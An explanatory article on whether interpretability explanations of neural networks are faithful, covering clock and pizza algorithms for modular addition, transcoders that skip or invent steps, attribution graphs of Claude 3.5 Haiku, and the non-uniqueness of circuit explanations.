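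Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the network's weights and activations and removing parts of its internal signals to see which were necessary. They did not write a new network by hand. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a similar network, which adds modulo 59, by reducing its representation of each number to three circles and discarding the rest. The network still got every sum right, so nothing outside those circles was necessary.

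The algorithm also helped to explain a puzzle about training. Such networks first memorise the sums in their training data and do badly on all others. Much later, they suddenly get the others right, which researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to track its parts during training, and found that the circular mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts responsible were present before the sudden improvement, which came as the network removed what it had memorised. This further supports the account, because the researchers worked out the algorithm from trained networks and it then helped to explain how those networks had developed.

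### The same answers by different steps

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with a slightly different design, in which attention always gave the two numbers equal weight and so could not be used to multiply them. This network still placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between them.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints between 1 and 3 and between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2 o'clock, while the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints are on the line that joins 2 and 8. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 5 are on another line, which passes halfway between 2 and 3. The network can therefore work out the answer from the line, which amounts to doubling the midpoint's direction, since twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the *pizza* algorithm,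 because the lines divide the circle into slices, and they call the earlier one the *clock* algorithm.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers and $\gamma$ is the angle of a possible answer, the scores are

$$\text{clock: }\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

$$\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero.

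| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | none (at the centre) | 1 | 0 |

Since 11 and 5 are opposite, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The same is true of 12 and 6, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two sums. The real network compensates by using several circles, so that numbers nearly opposite on one are in different positions on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

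Zhong and colleagues found two measurements that distinguish a clock network from a pizza network, which a list of correct answers cannot do. One of them, *distance irrelevance*, compares how much the score for the right answer varies among input pairs that are the same distance apart with how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance accounts for most of the variation, as in the pizza column of the table. The pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. This measurement uses only outputs, but it requires the exact scores, not just the winning answer.

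The other measurement, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the directions in which a small shift to each number's internal representation would raise the score of a given answer fastest. In a pizza network only the midpoint matters, so the best direction is the same for both numbers. In a clock network adding 1 and 3, the score for 4 rises fastest if the first point moves towards 1 o'clock and the second towards 3 o'clock. These directions are 60° apart, which gives a similarity of 0.5, where identical directions score 1. In the real networks, the average similarity was 99.37% for the pizza and 33.36% for the clock.

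The clock network and its near-twin learned the same task from the same data but worked differently, so it would have been a mistake to infer how the second worked from studying only the first. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions for working out a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and no remainder when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second to 4, 8 or 12, so the answer must be 4.

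Such clues are available only if the modulus has smaller factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues show that the networks use approximate clues. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Suppose the right answer is 12 on a 12-hour clock. Neurons that use the ordinary clock face give 12 a score of 1 and its neighbours, 11 and 1, a score of 0.87, so 12 is only just ahead. Other neurons use a circle with 150° for each hour, where the neighbours of 12 are 5 and 7. Adding the two sets of scores gives 12 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1. More circles make the right answer stand out more clearly, and the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

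They call this an *abstract algorithm*, a plan that leaves some details open. Breadth-first search, for example, explores a map in order of distance from the start, whether the program stores its list of places in a queue or a linked list. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can fill in the details very differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, denying that the two designs lead to distinct circuits. They treated all the neurons that share a representation as one object, compared the shapes of these objects across hundreds of circuits, and found that they were equivalent in the two designs.

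The pizza and clock networks still differ in the ways Zhong and colleagues measured, even though their shapes are equivalent. If we leave each network with one circle, the pizza network fails on pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, and the clock network doesn't. Predicting this failure requires knowing which of the two algorithms the network uses, but the abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces an even finer detail, which circles a network ends up with, to a kind of lottery among the network's random starting weights.

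The right level of description depends on which counterfactual questions we want to answer, so anyone claiming mechanistic faithfulness should specify the level. A clock network used as a stand-in for a pizza network would be faithful to the abstract algorithm but not to the steps that carry it out. A description of the abstract algorithm is still a claim about the mechanism, because it would be false for a network that looked up memorised answers, or one that added along a line and subtracted 12.

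The curve detectors can also be described at more than one level. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the separate detectors in InceptionV1 are fragments of a single ring that represents a curve's orientation, and that the neurons cover this ring coarsely, with gaps. The ring explains why some families of these neurons respond in the same way to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. Those neurons read a component of the ring that repeats every 180°. The neuron-by-neuron account is still needed to explain how the network builds its detectors from lines.

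### When the score prefers the worse circuit

For most language tasks, nobody can list the possible algorithms in advance, so researchers use automatic methods to propose circuits and usually choose between them by circuit faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing by score picks the better circuit.

The researchers compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the behaviour. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its probabilities matched the full model's. They also measured how often its chosen answer agreed with the full model's on 100 new prompts, using activations from other prompts as replacements. They called a pair of circuits *misranked* if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

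When the score also used activations from other prompts as replacements, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four discovery methods had produced the circuits. The tasks included Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John. Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model on only about one or two percentage points fewer answers than the other circuit. Some misranking is also expected, because a circuit can be closer to the model's probabilities overall and still choose a different answer more often.

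The mistakes were sometimes much worse when Geng and colleagues changed the replacement signals. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one already given. Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits for this task by swapping parts of a published circuit for other parts of the model. The score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts. With zeros it misranked 53.4%, which is worse than chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than those it ranked lower. But zeros worked better than averages when the published circuit for the Mary and John sentences was compared with edited versions of it. There, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs with averages and only 3.9% with zeros.

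Geng and colleagues also used small networks built to contain a known mechanism. In one of these, scoring with zeros misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited circuit, and the favoured circuits did worse by an average of 61 percentage points. Scoring with activations from other prompts misranked only 1.1% of the same comparisons.

They suggest that the replacement signals put a circuit's parts in unfamiliar conditions, so a circuit can score well because it happens to cope with those conditions. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the model's original signals at some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. They counted a selection as successful only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found a successful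 selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the mistakes in those cases. It does not give researchers an easy remedy, because the search relied on already knowing which circuit was better. The restored signals also come from parts of the model outside the circuit, and some of those parts may belong in the explanation.

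Geng and colleagues' own measure is also behavioural. They say it "tests one requirement of recovery", which is that a circuit should reproduce the model's answers on new prompts. The published circuit for the Mary and John sentences scores 99% on this measure, although it kept only 87% of the logit difference and failed the hardest completeness test. Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit uses the model's own steps. For example, a clock network could score 100% when compared with a pizza network that got every sum right, even though the two compute the sums differently.

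## Replacement models that swap in readable parts

The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John explained what certain attention heads did, but not what the blocks of neurons between them did. These blocks are hard to interpret because one neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Replacement models swap the blocks for larger ones whose units are easier to interpret.

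### From describing activations to imitating computation

Researchers call the new units *features*. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to text that is about to name a capital city. A *sparse autoencoder* finds features by learning to convert a list of, say, 2,000 activations into a much longer list of nearly all zeros, then rebuild the original list from the few active (nonzero) features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and it also penalises having many features active. With so few active at once, many features come to represent something a person can recognise.

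*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the *transcoder*, which is similar in design to an autoencoder but imitates what a block does to its input rather than reconstructing activations. The transcoder can therefore replace the block in the network, and researchers can trace how one feature affects another without going through the original neurons.

Olah admits that he didn't appreciate at the time how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder only describes what the activations contain, so a poor set of features may be awkward to work with but won't misrepresent how the block computes. A transcoder computes the block's output itself, so it can be accurate on its training data without computing that output the way the block does. Each transcoder has to reproduce its own block's output and not just the network's final answer,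 which somewhat limits how far its computation can differ from the original.

### Anthropic's replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the block at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W^{k\to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$ and $W^{k\to\ell}$ contains the weights with which those features write to layer $\ell$. Networks often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature instead of one per layer. Other groups have since taken up the method, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source library for it.

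The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each word. When the team swapped it in for all the blocks, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. Small errors build up because each layer works with the imperfect results of the layers before it.

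Later replacement models have matched their originals more closely on narrower tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with it 98.7% of the time on prompts from the tasks under study. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 blocks in an image generator. The resulting pictures had the same composition and objects as the original generator's and differed mostly in textures and other fine details.

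Ameisen and colleagues can match the original model exactly on a single prompt by using what they call a *local* replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and some scaling factors from the original's run on that prompt and keep them fixed. They also add an error term at each layer to correct the transcoder's mistakes. If the original block outputs 9 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 2.

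The match holds only for that prompt. Suppose we change the input so that the original block outputs 12 and the transcoder predicts 8. The error term is still 2, so the corrected prediction is 10 rather than 12. The error term guaranteed the perfect match on the original prompt, so that match was not evidence of how well the replacement would respond to the change.

Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct effects between features easy to calculate. A feature with activation $a_s$ that connects to another feature with weight $w_{s\to t}$ contributes

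$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to it. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the team keeps only the most influential parts and groups similar features by hand.

Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Error terms can also hide parts of the explanation. When the team gave the model a request, in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, it refused, but nearly everything in the graph above the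 scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### A feature that the original lacks

Olah's toy example shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when the original is completely understood. The original takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons for each number, so no input affects any other input's output. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training data the same list:

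$$p=[1,1,1,0,0,\ldots]$$

The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

Here $x$ is the input list, $p\cdot x$ is the sum of its first three numbers, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are trained numbers. The feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$. Handling $p$ the way the original does would take three active features, one for each 1 in the list, while memorising it takes only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours memorisation, and Olah found that this effect grew as the penalty got stronger and as $p$ appeared more often.

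Let $\lambda$ be 1 and $b$ be 2, and suppose no other feature is active near $p$. (Olah found that the ordinary features for these three inputs had shifted so they no longer responded to $p$.) We can then lower the first input and compare the first three outputs.

| First three inputs | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

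In the second row, the inputs add up to 2.5, so the feature's activation is 0.5 and it writes 0.5 to all three outputs. Anyone using the transcoder to work out what the first input does would conclude that it affects the second and third outputs. That would be wrong about the original network, because only the transcoder has that connection.

The mistake is visible in the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the two tables are

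$$J_{\text{original}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds a training penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the tables, which is 6 here. Computing the full tables would be very slow for a large network, but comparing how the original and its replacement respond to small changes in random directions gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy example, adding the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three inputs were still slightly off.

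The Jacobian penalty may work less well on real networks. A transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would alter the Jacobian while contributing little to the computation. Superposition also makes matching harder. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain many small side effects, and a transcoder that reproduced them all would include unnecessary detail. Olah therefore wants a closer match but not a perfect one, and it isn't clear how close it needs to be.

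In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original blocks in Google's Gemma 3 4B. At one late layer the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copied a single original neuron. The remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

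This is worrying because researchers turned to transcoders to get away from single neurons, yet the features that best match the original model's computation are largely the neurons they hoped to replace. The other features may still be real despite their low scores, since superposition would lower the similarity and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes. Transcoders also had features for particular two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the concepts that only transcoders reveal.

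### A lookup table in place of two steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues found an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". In a graph from ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. In general, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps in cross-layer graphs, compared with 3.7 in graphs from ordinary transcoders. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but if the original model does go back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it reaches the answer.

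*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network with known steps. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer finds the differences within each pair:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)\qquad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

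$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1)\qquad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1 and the output $i$ is 1. If we make $d$ true as well, $g$ drops to 0 and so does $i$.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty on active features, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network learned both steps.

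We can see the difference by intervening on the original network. If we stop $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from reaching its second layer, $i$ is always 0. The cross-layer transcoder computes the answer directly from the inputs, so its graph gives us no reason to expect any change.

Inputs outside the original 16 can expose it too. With $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original gives $e=3$ and $i=2$. A lookup table has no entry for $a=3$, so its answer depends on how its features happen to behave outside the cases they were trained on. We can see this by writing a one-step table with four neurons, one for each input that makes the expression true:

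$$\begin{aligned}&\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\&+\text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3)+\text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)\end{aligned}$$

This table gives the same answer as the original on all 16 inputs. But if we keep $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$ and increase $a$, their answers start to differ.

| $a$ | Original (two steps) | Lookup table (one step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

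The agreement at $a=3$ is a coincidence. The trained transcoder has different weights and would make different errors, but it was not trained to match the original on such inputs.

The cause seems to be that the penalty depends on the combined length of all the weights a feature writes with. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$, while two features that each write to one layer have a total of 2. Over ten layers, the figures are about 3.2 and 10. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes later results directly than when new features activate for each step. Penalising each layer separately might remove this advantage, but in an informal trial on another model, Qwen 3, active features were still spread across the layers in much the same way.

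### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the penalty has this effect in language models, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate too much of their computation in the early layers. The researchers found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained in a comparable way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, while the contribution from ordinary transcoders built up steadily across layers.

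The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes a standard software licence that grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. In the ordinary transcoders' graph, some features promoted forms of the word "sell" and others promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests the model combines general grammar with some memory of the licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features, so the prediction looked like pure recitation.

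Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the ordinary transcoders could be the ones that are wrong. However, the verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. Gemma therefore probably does use something like the verb features, and the cross-layer graph probably left it out. The figures for GPT-2 are weaker evidence, because they show where a transcoder performs a computation, which may not be where GPT-2 performs it.

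### Whether a skipped step matters if the predictions are right

In a discussion of the Boolean example, one critic asked the researchers to show inputs on which the transcoder and the original disagree. The critic argued that unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange, who proposed the study, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Like the one-neuron and two-neuron absolute-value networks, they would produce the same outputs through different steps.

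Another objection was that a one-step transcoder could be faithful, since a single layer could compute the Boolean function. Lange answered that it would not be faithful, because the original network uses two separate steps and the transcoder is meant to show how that network solved the task.

The critic's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a model will output, but it is too narrow for anyone who plans to change the model or monitor its internal states. Suppose we delete the fact that 7 × 8 = 56 from both of Lange's multipliers. The one that uses the school method will now get 17 × 8 wrong, while the one that adds repeatedly will still get it right. If two accounts agreed about every input and every intervention, it would be hard to say how they differed, and the critic would have a much stronger case.

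### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Researchers don't know the true steps a large language model takes, but they can test a graph's predictions by intervening on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

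In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues treated these routes as a hypothesis about the original model, since the graph describes the replacement model. They fixed their groups of features before testing them on the original.

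When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

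This is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state would have been unlikely to produce the new state's capital. The result is weaker evidence about how much the step normally contributes, because the researchers pushed features to negative values rather than just switching them off, and the model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

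Some of the other results are less informative than they look. In these experiments, the researchers hold the blocks' outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights that produced the arrow in the graph, so the experiment is bound to confirm the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free" and that the real test is whether the later knock-on effects occur. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which this method doesn't guarantee.

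Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly by size. When they made matching changes to the original and the local replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. Larger replacement models matched the original's next word more often but seemed slightly less faithful to its mechanisms in this test.

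Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas prompt is one of these. Even there, the interventions tested steps already in the graph, so they might not have revealed a missing one. In the Boolean network, a researcher could test the transcoder's arrow from $a$ to the final answer by changing $a$ in the original network. The answer would often change as predicted, and the researcher might never learn that the original network first compared $a$ with $b$.

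## Whether a network has one correct explanation

The Dallas experiments supported one account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a state capital, but that support is weak if a rival account would have passed the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would single out its value. If we can measure only the sum of two numbers, for example, no amount of data will identify either number. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards for accepting explanations.

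Two explanations of a network can both be true. The clock algorithm, for example, describes the same network in more detail than the abstract algorithm behind it. Méloux and colleagues call explanations *incompatible* if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about which algorithm it runs or which neurons carry out its steps.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

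The following network computes XOR, the function used in the Boolean example. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are 1 for true and 0 for false.

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a+b)\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)\qquad h_3=\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

$$y=0.6+0.4\,h_1-1.4\,h_2-0.6\,h_3$$

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

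To explain this network as a logic circuit, we must decide which activations of each neuron count as true. The choice is easy for $h_2$, which is 1 only when both inputs are true, and for $h_3$, which is 1 only when neither is. But $h_1$ takes three values. If 1 and 2 both count as true, $h_1$ means "at least one input is true", and the output is true when $h_1$ is true and $h_2$ is false. If only 2 counts as true, $h_1$ means "both inputs are true", and the output is true when all three neurons are false. Both readings fit every row of the table.

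The circuit isn't unique either. If we delete $h_1$ and treat any output above 0.5 as true, the other two neurons still get all four answers right.

Méloux and colleagues trained a slightly larger network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and searched it exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Each of these had an average of 535.8 consistent readings as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They then took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 mappings that passed their test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

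The total of 45,500 probably overstates the problem. In the three-neuron example, $h_1$ counts how many inputs are true, and we had to choose between two readings only because we required it to be true or false. Some of the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted may differ only because of the same requirement. However, the 85 circuits don't depend on how anyone reads the neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

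The number of explanations fell when a network learned several logic gates at once, although there was no clear change beyond four gates. A network that performs more tasks has fewer neurons left for redundant routes. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks, have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

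Researchers have since looked for alternative circuits in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of important neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model must contain several circuits that share few connections but give the same answers. A large model has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly identical outputs, and a small difference won't change an answer that scores well above the others.

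Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that structurally different circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights performed the same function, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare how the circuits respond to new inputs and interventions, because counting them isn't enough.

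### Causal abstraction

When Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, they tested it with *causal abstraction*, a precise criterion for whether a network carries out an algorithm. This requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs are matched or both are mismatched. The obvious algorithm works out $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, then $B_2$, whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same.

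A simplified version of their example network takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

$$h_3=\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4)\qquad h_4=\text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

$$y=\left|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\right|$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". The first two neurons are both 0 when the first pair matches, so we can map them to $B_1$, and we can map the other two to $B_2$. To test the mapping for $B_1$, we perform an *interchange intervention*, which gives part of the network the values it would have had on a different input:

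1. Run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 1, or "no".
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0 and record the first two neurons, which are 1 and 0.
3. Run it on 1, 1, 1, 0 again, but force the first two neurons to be 1 and 0. The output is now 0, or "yes".
4. Make the same change in the algorithm by switching $B_1$ to "mismatched". Both pairs now count as mismatched, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

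The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. If one neuron's activation is $u+v$ and another's is $u-v$, neither neuron represents $u$, but half their sum does. Researchers therefore usually let the mapping combine activations before dividing the results into groups. A *linear* mapping can only add and subtract multiples of the activations. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody could match groups of neurons to $B_1$ and $B_2$ in a network trained on the puzzle, but that a linear mapping was enough to reveal them. Researchers often train such a mapping to make the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts, so it is important to know how much of the agreement comes from the network and how much from the mapping.

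### Any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping. They proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, provided that:

- someone could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as with pieces of text
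- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer
- the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network gives the right answers.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable for most networks people would study, although the second and third can fail.

If every input produces different activations, those activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then label them with the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When we swap in a different value, the mapping can translate the swap into activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network supplies only activations that identify the input and a way to produce an answer. A perfect score with an unrestricted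 mapping is therefore no evidence that the network uses one algorithm for the task rather than another.

Researchers may not be able to find every such mapping in practice. Sutter and colleagues also tried to match a network for the puzzle to an odd algorithm whose only intermediate step is to store the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50% for every kind of mapping they trained, probably because even the most complicated ones were too small.

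Their results on language models were more worrying. They used sentences like those about Mary and John to test whether an algorithm matched four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable for whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, yet non-linear mappings scored 100% on all four sizes before any training, when the weights were random and the models could not have contained the algorithm.

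These scores came from new sentences, so the mappings had not just memorised particular examples. But the sentences reused names from the mappings' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested mappings on names absent from that data, the scores were low. An algorithm that compares positions should work for any name, so the low scores suggested that the mappings had learned something about the names instead.

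### Rocks, walls and computer programs

Philosophers had a similar argument long before interpretability research. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that on a loose enough definition, an ordinary object such as a rock implements every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle later made a similar claim, that the wall behind him implements a word processor. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states, and a program alternates between states A and B. We can label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B. Under this mapping the rock has run the program, and with other labels it has run any other four-step program.

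The usual reply is that implementing a program takes more than a matching sequence of events. The labels cover only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the program had started in state B or received a different input. David Chalmers added that a program's state usually has several parts, and that each must correspond to a separate part of the object, with the right causal relations between them.

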